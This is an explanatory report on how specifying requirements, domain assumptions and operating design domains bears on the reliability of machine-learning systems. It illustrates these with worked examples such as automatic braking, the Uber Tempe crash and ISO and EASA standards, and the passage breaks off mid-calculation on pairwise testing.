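# Problem-domain specification and the reliability of machine learning systems

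## How a learned system is built and what reliability means

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples. Developers collect cases whose answers they already know and run an algorithm that searches for a function to reproduce those answers, instead of writing out the steps themselves. Spam filters, credit scores, language models and systems that read medical images are all built this way. The method is most useful where nobody can write down the rules, so much of what the program should do is left unspecified.

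A system's *problem domain* is the part of the world where it is meant to have an effect, including the objects, regularities and people there. Specifying a problem domain means stating what it contains and what people want to be true there once the system is in use. Engineers reserve the noun "specification" for a narrower statement of what the system itself must do. *Reliability* is, roughly, the ability to do what people require, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. People must therefore specify what they require before anyone can check whether a system is reliable.

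### Learning from examples

The basic theory concerns supervised learning, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan break down into a few parts in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The developer has pairs (X, Y), where the input X describes a case, such as the text of an email, and the label Y gives the answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". The theory assumes that the pairs are random draws from a single probability distribution, the *training distribution*. The developer then picks a function, the *predictor*, from some class of candidates to turn inputs into labels as accurately as possible.

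An invented case shows the procedure at its smallest. A fruit wholesaler wants to know which crates of pears the shops will send back, and has records of eight crates:

| Hours above 8 °C in the lorry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the shop send the crate back? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Let the candidates be all rules of the form "the shop will send the crate back if it spent at least *t* hours above 8 °C", with *t* a whole number. A *loss* puts a price on each prediction, here 0 for a correct one and 1 for a mistake. Training consists of finding the candidate with the lowest average loss on the examples,

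$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where *f* is the candidate, *n* the number of examples and ℓ the loss. A threshold of 3 hours makes three mistakes in eight, an average loss of 0.375. Thresholds of 6, 7 and 8 hours make one mistake each, on the crate that came back after only two warm hours, and no other threshold does as well. A neural network goes through the same exercise with millions or billions of adjustable numbers in place of *t*, and its training algorithm improves them step by step because it cannot try every combination.

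The thresholds 6, 7 and 8 are tied, but for a crate that spends seven hours in the warm, 6 and 7 predict a return and 8 does not. The records contain no such crate. Widening the class of candidate rules makes the problem worse. The rule "the shop sends back crates with exactly 2, 8, 9, 10 or 12 warm hours" makes no mistakes on the eight examples, but it predicts that a crate with eleven warm hours will sell. This is *overfitting*, where a rule fits the accidents of the sample. Domingos points out in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* that a rule that just lists the positive examples fails on every new positive case, even when the training data contain no errors.

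The wholesaler avoids the silly rule by considering only thresholds. This restriction is an example of *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Every learning method needs it. Domingos considers a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables. A million examples leave 2<sup>100</sup> − 10<sup>6</sup> combinations with unknown answers, and without some further assumption, no way of filling them in beats tossing a coin. Learning succeeds in practice because the functions people care about are far from arbitrary. For instance, similar cases tend to have similar labels.

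However, a bias can improve predictions even if it is false. In an experiment that Domingos describes, sets of if-then rules determined the correct answers. With up to 1,000 examples, a simple method that wrongly assumed a straight-line boundary between the classes was still more accurate than a method that learned rules, because it needed less data to produce stable results. Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that a predictor has captured how its domain works.

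### What a held-out test guarantees

Since a predictor can score perfectly on its own training examples and be useless, developers keep some examples back and use them only for evaluation. This is the *held-out test*. The quantity they would like to know is the expected error, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

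the average loss over the whole distribution, as if one could observe infinitely many cases. They give three conditions under which the average loss on the test examples measures it. The test data must be independent of the predictor, they must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

How many are enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. For losses between 0 and 1 and *m* test examples, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound

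$$R(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 test examples give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points and 10,000 give about 1.4. Eight crates of pears would give 48 points, which is next to nothing. The formula contains no term for the complexity of the predictor, so a one-number threshold and an enormous neural network get the same margin from the same test. For large networks this is a great convenience. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees based on training error alone, but Grote and colleagues explain that these depend on limits to the richness of the candidate class, limits that deep learning commonly ignores.

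The 95% in the guarantee describes the procedure before anyone draws the test examples, and a particular test set may still be unrepresentative. Strictly speaking, a test set should also be used only once. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because a developer who tries many predictors on it and keeps the best will underestimate that predictor's true error. Developers are less strict in practice, but this seems to have done less harm than one might fear. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers collected new images for heavily used image-recognition tests. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. On one interpretation, accuracy fell because the new images differed from the old ones.

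The independence of test questions from training data is harder to defend for models trained on much of the internet, which may have included those questions. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on such questions can estimate its accuracy only if a small number of distinct cases make up nearly all of the distribution. Some uses meet this condition. For example, passengers keep asking a transit company's chatbot what a monthly pass costs, and its answer counts whether or not the question was in the training data.

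### What the guarantee leaves open

Even a perfectly conducted held-out test measures only average performance over one distribution, judged against recorded labels. Rare cases barely affect that average. If a dangerous situation makes up one case in 10,000 and the predictor gets it wrong every time, this lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this difficulty a major obstacle to showing that self-driving cars are safe. Civil aviation, by comparison, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

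The guarantee also does not hold for each individual case. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and who is right 95% of the time on average. The doctor could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach that average by being right more often for older patients. Earlier proofs, which the paper restates, show that for continuous inputs, any method that is right 95% of the time for each individual, whatever the distribution, must give ranges of infinite expected length.

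They then try a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to meet it is to widen all the ranges until they are right 99.5% of the time on average, and their main theorem shows that no method does essentially better. Methods can improve on this if the requirement covers only a restricted family of groups, such as patients who resemble one another on some measure. Someone has to choose that family, because it can't be determined from the data.

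The *deployment distribution*, the distribution of cases the system meets in use, may also differ from the training distribution, in which case the theory gives no guarantee. Grote and colleagues mention COVID-19, whose early symptoms lost much of their predictive value as the virus mutated. Sometimes the system itself causes the change, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to change its policy, which alters the course of the epidemic. The choice among predictors with the same held-out score can matter too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that such predictors may behave very differently in deployment.

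Finally, the test assumes the labels are correct. The wholesaler's records show which crates the shops sent back, but a shop may return sound pears because it ordered too many. Labels can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test in which an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they dropped the faulty tasks, measured accuracy rose for all the models. The models' stated confidence also matched their results better, because the test no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

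### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and trust

Writers on machine learning often use "reliability" and "robustness" interchangeably. In statistical learning theory, as Grote and colleagues present it, reliability is accuracy on new cases from the training distribution. They treat robustness separately, as a relation between a predictor and something that may change. A predictor is robust to a change in the deployment distribution, for example, if its performance stays reasonably stable. Which changes count and how much loss of performance is tolerable depend on the context and on how serious errors would be, so a claim that a predictor is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the change.

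*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts an international standard's definition, under which a reliable item does what people require of it and does not fail during a stated period and in stated conditions. This report uses the term in that sense. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A benchmark average supplies part of the evidence, but it does not define failure or describe the operating conditions.

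A measure from Rabanser and colleagues shows how much reliability can differ between systems with the same accuracy. They run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose one AI agent succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task, and another always succeeds at eight out of ten tasks and always fails at the other two. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1. Users of the second agent can learn which two tasks not to give it.

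Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, while an overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and well-founded confidence, improved only slightly. The study covers two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, and weighting the components differently would change the overall scores. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reliability improves automatically with accuracy.

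Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. NIST makes validity and reliability a necessary condition for it and adds six further characteristics, including security, privacy and fairness. Philosophers ask when a person is justified in relying on a system's output. One answer that Grote and colleagues discuss, computational reliabilism, bases this justification on safeguards such as validation, a history of successful use and expert judgement. They worry that it presupposes settled standards of use in fields where machine learning is disrupting those standards.

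### Written rules and trained ones

Suppose an engineer at the wholesaler's had written the rule "hold back any crate with seven or more warm hours". The code could be identical to the trained predictor's, but the basis for choosing seven would be different. The trained predictor's threshold came from eight crates and a tie-break. The engineer can say that she took hers from a study of how pears soften, that it applies to one variety, and that she chose to err on the side of caution. A colleague can dispute any of these reasons before any lorry leaves.

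*Learning by Design* (2021) separates the learner, a program that a person designs, from the model that training produces, whose behaviour that person determines only indirectly. As a result, much of what a conventional project would write down is never written. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) examined which measures in an established software quality standard a trained component would disrupt, and found that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness affected the most measures.

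Understanding how a learned system works may matter less than engineers suppose. Medicine relies on many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops an argument by the philosopher Alex London that the use of machine learning could be justified in a similar way, through disciplined testing such as randomised trials. The comparison is fair, and it shows that a system need not be fully understood before anyone uses it. But a drug trial tests a particular treatment on particular kinds of patient for a particular outcome, and somebody has to write those down before the trial begins.

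The wholesaler has not recorded which seasons, varieties and lorries the rule should work for, which leaves a gap in the *inputs*. The *outputs* also have a gap, because a returned crate is not the same as a spoiled one. The crate that came back after two warm hours may have held pears that were overripe when picked. Ripeness, which nobody recorded, would then be a *hidden variable*. It is also unclear whether the threshold *corresponds* to anything that happens inside a pear.

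## Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

The rule "hold back any crate with seven or more warm hours" describes what the wholesaler's program should do. The wholesaler's goal is for the shops to stop getting spoiled pears. The rule helps only if pears spoil after about seven warm hours and the thermometer in the lorry works. Software engineers have names for these three kinds of statement, and a condition that connects them. They developed both for programs that people write by hand.

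The three terms come from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), from which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes its definitions for students. In the paper, the "machine" is the system that a project will build. A *requirement* is something the customer wants to be true in the problem domain because of the machine. A *domain assumption* is a statement about the problem domain that is true whatever the machine does. A *specification* states what the machine must do, in a form that programmers can implement directly. Zave has since written that, for requirements, the environment around the machine is "the only thing".

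### The world and the machine's boundary

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to explain the difference between requirements, domain assumptions and specifications. A passenter who presses a button wants the lift to come and stop level with the floor. The controller cannot directly access the car's position or speed. It can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read the buttons and the sensors in the shaft. Whether the car stops level therefore also depends on facts about the lift. The sensor at each floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor turns on will stop the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead, the same program will stop it 3.75 inches too high, and inspecting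 the code will not reveal why.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) allows a specification to mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, to constrain only what the machine controls, and to depend only on what has already happened. Its example is a turnstile at a zoo, where the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments. This is a requirement but not a specification, because the machine gets no signal when a visitor has entered and cannot make anyone insert a coin. But visitors must push the barrier to get in, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The machine can therefore meet the requirement by locking and unlocking the barrier at the right moments.

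Software alone can't meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't tell passengers apart, so the building would need new equipment.

### How the three fit together

Zave and Jackson's condition is

$$D, S \models R,$$

where *D* stands for the domain assumptions, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. It means that *R* is true in every situation in which *D* and *S* are both true. Jackson stresses that *R* must follow without any further knowledge of the world. If an engineer needs one more fact to complete the argument, that fact belongs in *D*. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls this a satisfaction argument and adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. Otherwise the argument is worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction.

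Consider a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with the requirement that it never runs into one. A car travelling at speed *v*, whose brakes come on after a delay *t*, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where μ measures the grip of the road and *g* is 9.8 m/s². Suppose *D* states that the car travels at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), that μ is at least 0.7, and that any pedestrian in the car's path is visible from at least 12 metres away. *S* states that the brakes come on fully within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view. The car then stops within 3 + 7.3 = 10.3 metres, so *R* follows. (The numbers are invented.)

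The requirement can fail because *D* is false. On ice, with μ at 0.2, the car needs 28.5 metres to stop, so it can hit someone even though the software meets its specification. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes. He also describes a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off, although the air conditioning can also speed up the engine on a hot day.

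*S* may instead be too weak. If it allows a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car needs 13.3 metres and *R* no longer follows, even though the road is dry and the software meets its specification.

Finally, *R* may be misstated. The argument can then be valid and all its premises true, but people still do not get what they want. A car that brakes hard for every shadow never hits a pedestrian, but the lorry behind may run into it. The requirement also leaves out cyclists.

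Testing a program against its specification finds only ordinary bugs, where the program does not do what the specification requires. These failures are of a different kind, and to find them someone has to study the setting where the program is used and talk to the people there.

Vague terms make domain assumptions harder to find. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator detected only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. According to Jackson, the mistake was easy to make because nobody had said exactly what "shut" meant. He recommends writing a *designation* for every basic term, which is an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. Such rules are never perfect, and he warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited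 number of exceptions.

Engineers can nevertheless look for domain assumptions systematically. Jackson's *problem frames* (Cox, Hall and Rapanotti review the research on them) are patterns for recurring kinds of problem, such as controlling equipment on an operator's commands or displaying information about part of the world. An engineer draws the machine, the parts of the world around it and the events they share. Some parts, such as tyres, are causal, which means they react predictably. Others, such as pedestrians, are "biddable", which means one can ask them to behave in a certain way but not compel them. Pedestrians may therefore not use a crossing, even if the design assumes they will. Van Lamsweerde calls such an assumption an expectation, and somebody may have to do something to make it true, such as putting up railings.

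He also describes *obstacle analysis*, in which engineers suppose that an assumption is false and work out what could make it so. The air conditioning is one cause they find this way. If the causes are likely and serious enough, the engineers change the assumption or add a requirement.

### When examples replace the specification

The braking specification above breaks Jackson and Zave's rules because "a pedestrian comes into view" describes the world, and the machine receives only pixel values from its camera. A proper specification would define which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, but nobody knows how to write that definition. Developers therefore collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and train a predictor.

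The examples stand in for the missing part of *S*, but they also bring in unwritten domain assumptions. The images come from particular cameras, streets and seasons, and show people of particular heights in particular clothes. Anyone who uses the predictor assumes that the link between pixels and pedestrians will be the same elsewhere, so *D* now depends on how the images were collected.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers trained predictors on chest scans of COVID-19 patients and, for comparison, a common set of scans of children. The predictors distinguished adults from children. The developers had in effect assumed that the two sets differed only in the disease. If anyone had written this assumption down, a radiologist would have rejected it at once.

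It also becomes harder to tell which part of the condition has failed. When a learned detector misses a child, engineers have no document to check, so one may blame *D* because the child was barely visible, and another may blame *S* because the training images contained too few children.

Missing specifications also disrupt ordinary quality control. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima and colleagues analysed SQuARE, a standard that defines quality measures as formulas over counts. Functional correctness, for example, is 1 − *A*/*B*, where *A* is the number of incorrect functions and *B* the number of functions considered. They checked whether each of four characteristics of learned models would prevent engineers from properly measuring 366 such quantities. Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 were problematic. The lack of a requirements specification accounted for eight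 of these, the lack of robustness for seven, and the lack of a design specification and the lack of interpretability together for the other five.

Functional correctness is hard to measure because both the number of functions, *B*, and the number of errors, *A*, are hard to count. In a pedestrian detector, it is unclear whether detecting a child and detecting an old man with an umbrella are one function or two. Errors are hard to count because a slight change in the input can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Engineers also cannot count the contexts in which a product must work if nobody has listed them.

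The 20 problems found in 1,464 combinations could still be serious, because the tally gives every combination the same weight. The affected quantities include those for correctness, fault tolerance and the average time between failures, which are central to reliability. The analysis also depends on the judgement of the three researchers, who classified the combinations themselves and ran no experiment.

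### Finding missing assumptions through failures

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose finding the missing assumptions by making the system fail. They call their method REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail") and demonstrate it on automatic braking.

Engineers first write a grammar of what can vary between scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. A scenario is one concrete version of the domain, written *D*(θ), where θ stands for the chosen values. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios and runs them in a simulator. It then bases new scenarios mainly on those that led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.

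A failure counts only if the scenario is one that the system ought to handle:

$$D(\theta), S \not\models R \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_{\text{valid}}(D(\theta)) = \text{true}.$$

Here Φ<sub>valid</sub> checks that the scenario is physically plausible and within the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work. The failure is *valid* if the car hits a child on an ordinary street, but *spurious* if it hits someone in a scenario outside those conditions, because that scenario broke the domain assumptions. A spurious failure may still show the engineers that they had not stated the limits clearly enough.

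They then group the valid failures and look for obstacles. An obstacle is a condition *O* that arises in the failing scenario and rules out the requirement:

$$D(\theta), S \models O \quad \text{and} \quad O \Rightarrow \neg R.$$

In the braking example, bad weather is an obstacle because it undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible. A child's small size in the image is also an obstacle, but in this case the assumption may hold and the detector may still miss a child the camera can see. Separating these cases helps settle the dispute about whether to blame *D* or *S*.

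Engineers can repair *S* by changing the training data, the model or the braking logic. They can also make *R* more precise, or state previously hidden limits in *D*. Then they search for failures again, because a repair may cause new ones. Bennaceur and colleagues do not guarantee that this process ends.

Repairing *D* takes particular care because, as van Lamsweerde points out, engineers can negotiate requirements but not facts. Declaring that a car is not for use in fog will not keep it out of fog. That requires an addition to *S*, such as a rule that switches off automatic driving when visibility is poor. Without such an addition, a company could make any embarrassing failure "spurious" by narrowing the stated conditions.

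For their experiments, Bennaceur and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA and a small image detector, YOLOv5s, which had learned from a general set of labelled images. In 25 runs with fixed weather, it detected both adults and children unreliably. When they varied only the pedestrian's size, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was more stable. They also ran 15 simulations for each combination of distance, direction and pedestrian type, 15 each for adults and children in varied clothing, and 5 for each pedestrian type in 50% fog. The car had trouble with an adult at short distance and braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes. In the fog, it always missed the children. They then tried four repairs to *S*:

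| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, and processing time from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled child pedestrians | In scenarios that had failed, collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training using 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; the failures with children and fog remained |
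| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs); the car stopped for every adult in the brightness tests |

Finally, they changed *R* and *D* on paper by adding limits on visibility, thresholds for delay and confidence, and weaker guarantees for uncertain cases.

The results show that an explicit search can turn a vague complaint about poor detection into specific obstacles and repairs. Some of the interpretation is less convincing. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger detector's late braking on its longer processing time, but a car at 36 km/h travels only 1.6 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed. They also conclude that the system needs coordinated repairs to several layers, although further training alone fixed the problems with children and fog. The gentle braking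 fixed a different problem with clothing, and they don't report how often the more cautious car braked unnecessarily.

The samples are also small. If they repeated the fog test with five runs per pedestrian type, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The 1,000 child pedestrians came from a dataset of pedestrians simulated in CARLA, so the training examples were more like the tests than like a real street.

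Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No drivers, pedestrians or practising engineers took part, so the researchers chose the goals and decided which failures mattered. They grouped the failures largely by hand. They did not compare REAL with another approach, and they credit the improvements to the repairs and describe REAL as the structure for choosing among them. The search also cannot find anything the grammar leaves out. The experiments included no dog running into the road and no pedestrian falling over, for example, and somebody would have to think of these events before the algorithm could try them.

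### Whether the data can be the specification

People use machine learning to recognize pedestrians because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. The software engineering researcher Christian Kästner has argued that, even without such a definition, the data or the trained model serves as a specification. The course slides *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (El-Soufi and Fleischmann, 2020) summarize the argument: the model is a specification, and if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

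When a trained model makes a wrong prediction, there is often no programming error, because the code carries out the model faithfully. The important question is whether the model suits the problem, and requirements engineers ask the same question about a written specification.

But treating the model as *S* does not supply *R* or *D*. The COVID-19 predictors fitted their data, so anyone who took the data as the specification would have found nothing wrong with them. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the predictors with what doctors wanted, which was to detect the disease. A model is also hard to reason about as a specification, because nobody can follow a satisfaction argument with millions of numbers as a premise, and those numbers may all change whenever developers retrain the model.

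Kuwajima and colleagues defend a more demanding version of the idea, in which the test data serve as the requirements specification. The developers and their client agree on the composition of the test data before anyone collects them, whereas an ordinary held-out test uses part of whatever data exist. In their example of a driving system, 40% of the test cases come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own performance targets. On fine days, for instance, the model should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. This puts part of *D* back in writing, where people can dispute it, but it still leaves out any condition that nobody thought to include.

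An incomplete description can still be useful. Jackson and Zave did not know what their turnstile would do if it received two unlocking signals in a row, so they deliberately left this unspecified. Kuwajima and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers of learned systems write down as much as they can and let examples cover the rest.

One thing they can often write down is an *invariance*, a change to the input that should not change the output. For a predictor *f* and an image *x*, they might require that

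$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

so that no change smaller than ε alters the answer. This needs no definition of a pedestrian. Engineers can measure how large a change the predictor tolerates around a given image, and for some neural networks a program such as Reluplex can either prove that such a property holds or produce a counterexample.

Invariances are only part of a specification, since a predictor that answers "pedestrian" to every image satisfies all of them. Engineers also need to understand the domain to choose which invariances to require. For example, a driving system should ignore the colour of a coat but not the colour of a traffic light. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of the research literature, reports that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the domain.

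*If a human can see it, so should your system* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human ability to set reliability requirements for vision systems. Engineers can show people darkened or blurred images, find the point at which they stop recognising a pedestrian, and require the predictor to do at least as well up to that point. This way, engineers need not define a pedestrian or pick an arbitrary ε.

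A requirement of this kind concerns the detector, but people on the street want the car not to hit them. In thick fog, a detector may do as well as any human and still detect a child too late. Other parts of *D* and *S* then have to supply the rest of the argument. If fog cuts visibility to 5 metres, the braking formula gives a maximum speed of about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), and the specification must also include that limit.

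## Inputs: stating and testing the operating conditions

A car's *operational design domain*, or ODD, states the roads, weather, light and traffic in which its makers claim it is safe. It can include, for example, a speed limit for fog. The term comes from driving, and aviation regulators now use it for machine learning in aircraft. Every learned system raises the same question of which inputs anyone claims it works for.

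### Four sets of cases

Four sets of cases are easy to confuse. The first contains every input in the format that the predictor accepts. A pedestrian detector that takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels gives an answer for every possible image of that size, including television static. The second set is the training data, which represent a tiny fraction of those images. The third is the ODD, which contains the cases that the makers intend the system to handle, and they may draw it wider or narrower than the training data. The fourth contains the cases that the system encounters in use.

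Suppose developers train the detector in the automatic braking car on images of dry streets and snowy ones. The company approves the car for dry weather and light rain, but not for snow, because it has not tested the brakes there. The sets then come apart:

| Case | Accepts | Training data | ODD | Meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on a crossing, dry afternoon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult on a crossing, light rain at dusk | yes | no | yes | yes |
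| Adult on a crossing, snow | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Television static | yes | no | no | no |

The rainy evening is the most troubling case. The company has promised that the car can cope with it, but the detector was trained on no such images. The detector will still produce an answer, and the held-out test will not reveal the problem, because the test images come from the same dry and snowy streets as the training images. The snowy case shows that an ODD describes the whole car, since the detector may recognise people in snow perfectly well and still not prevent a collision if the car cannot stop.

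In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and whenever the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside crossings.

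The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. But the design relied on a domain assumption that is obviously false on city streets. The car accepted the input, but nobody had designed for this case, even though it occurred on an established test route.

### Writing the conditions down

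Car makers take the term ODD from J3016, a taxonomy by the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car must bring itself to safety if nobody takes over. A level 5 car would have an unlimited ODD. *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes the latest major update to J3016, which clarified the distinction between levels 3 and 4.

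J3016 defines an ODD but does not set a format for writing one. *Road Vehicles* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, supplies a format that sorts conditions under three headings. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust and the quality of the data connection. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each heading is divided into finer attributes, and the writer of an ODD must give an objective measure for each one. A car that can handle only light rain, for example, needs a limit such as "less than 2.5 mm per hour", because "rain" would include a downpour.

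The braking example shows why the conditions need to refer to each other. It assumed a speed of at most 36 km/h, a view of at least 12 metres and a road grip μ of at least 0.7. A car cannot easily measure grip before it brakes, so an ODD has to describe the road through things the car can observe, such as rain and temperature. If rain lowers μ to 0.5, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of 13.2 metres from 36 km/h, which is more than the 12 metres the car may be able to see, and 9.6 metres from 30 km/h. The ODD could therefore allow 36 km/h on dry roads and 30 km/h in light rain. ISO gives a similar example with limits of 70 and 40 km/h, and it also allows limits on time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

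Two rules determine whether the ODD includes conditions that the writer doesn't mention. If the writer chooses a broad attribute, the ODD includes everything under it. If the writer names a zone, the ODD includes everything inside it except what the writer explicitly excludes. A company that writes only "all streets in the city centre" therefore also includes any street markets and roadworks there.

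ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions of the place where people want to use the car. A city council could describe its streets this way before inviting bids. The standard is inconsistent about which of the two is usually larger, but it is clear that if the place has conditions outside the ODD, the car needs ways to deal with them, such as a safe stop. Tests should cover driving within the ODD, crossing its boundary, and attempts to switch on the system outside it, which the car should refuse.

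These rules apply to a vehicle as a whole, and a neural network inside it needs a more detailed description. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in mass-produced road vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. Its final draft has a clause on refining the input space definition, and the document treats a dataset as having its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, refines the safety requirements and the input space definition together in repeated rounds.

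The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly separates two layers of operating conditions. It uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the complete system and reserves "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the machine learning component. As an invented example, the operational domain of a system that guides landings might be "by day, in clear weather", and the ODD would add ranges for the distance to the runway, the camera's angle and the height of the sun. EASA wants experts to check whether the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them are correct and complete. Developers then collect data to match.

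Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from one layer to the next. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, suggest a starting point. They describe an operational design domain (ODD) by the parameters of the data and the categories of data a system may encounter in operation, instead of by driving-style scenarios.

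Most of these documents are changing in 2026. EASA gives the dates for its own documents in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), and it invited comments on the latest draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

| Document | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Edition of April 2021; ISO lists the joint version, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, as "to be revised" |
| ISO 34503 | First edition, August 2023; current |
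| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; "to be revised" since February 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 from March 2024; Issue 03, proposed on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation |
| EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal of November 2025, responding to the EU's AI Act |

EASA says Issue 02 is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. An applicant can use it to prepare for approval, but complying with it does not guarantee approval.

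### Ten factors with five levels

Once an ODD is on paper, somebody has to test the system against it. Suppose the engineers pick ten factors for the braking car, such as rain, light, road type and the pedestrian's size, and divide each into five levels. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

At one simulation a minute, testing each combination once would take more than 18 years. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day, but removing them rarely leaves few enough to test.

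A common way out is *pairwise testing*, which covers every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, so the total is

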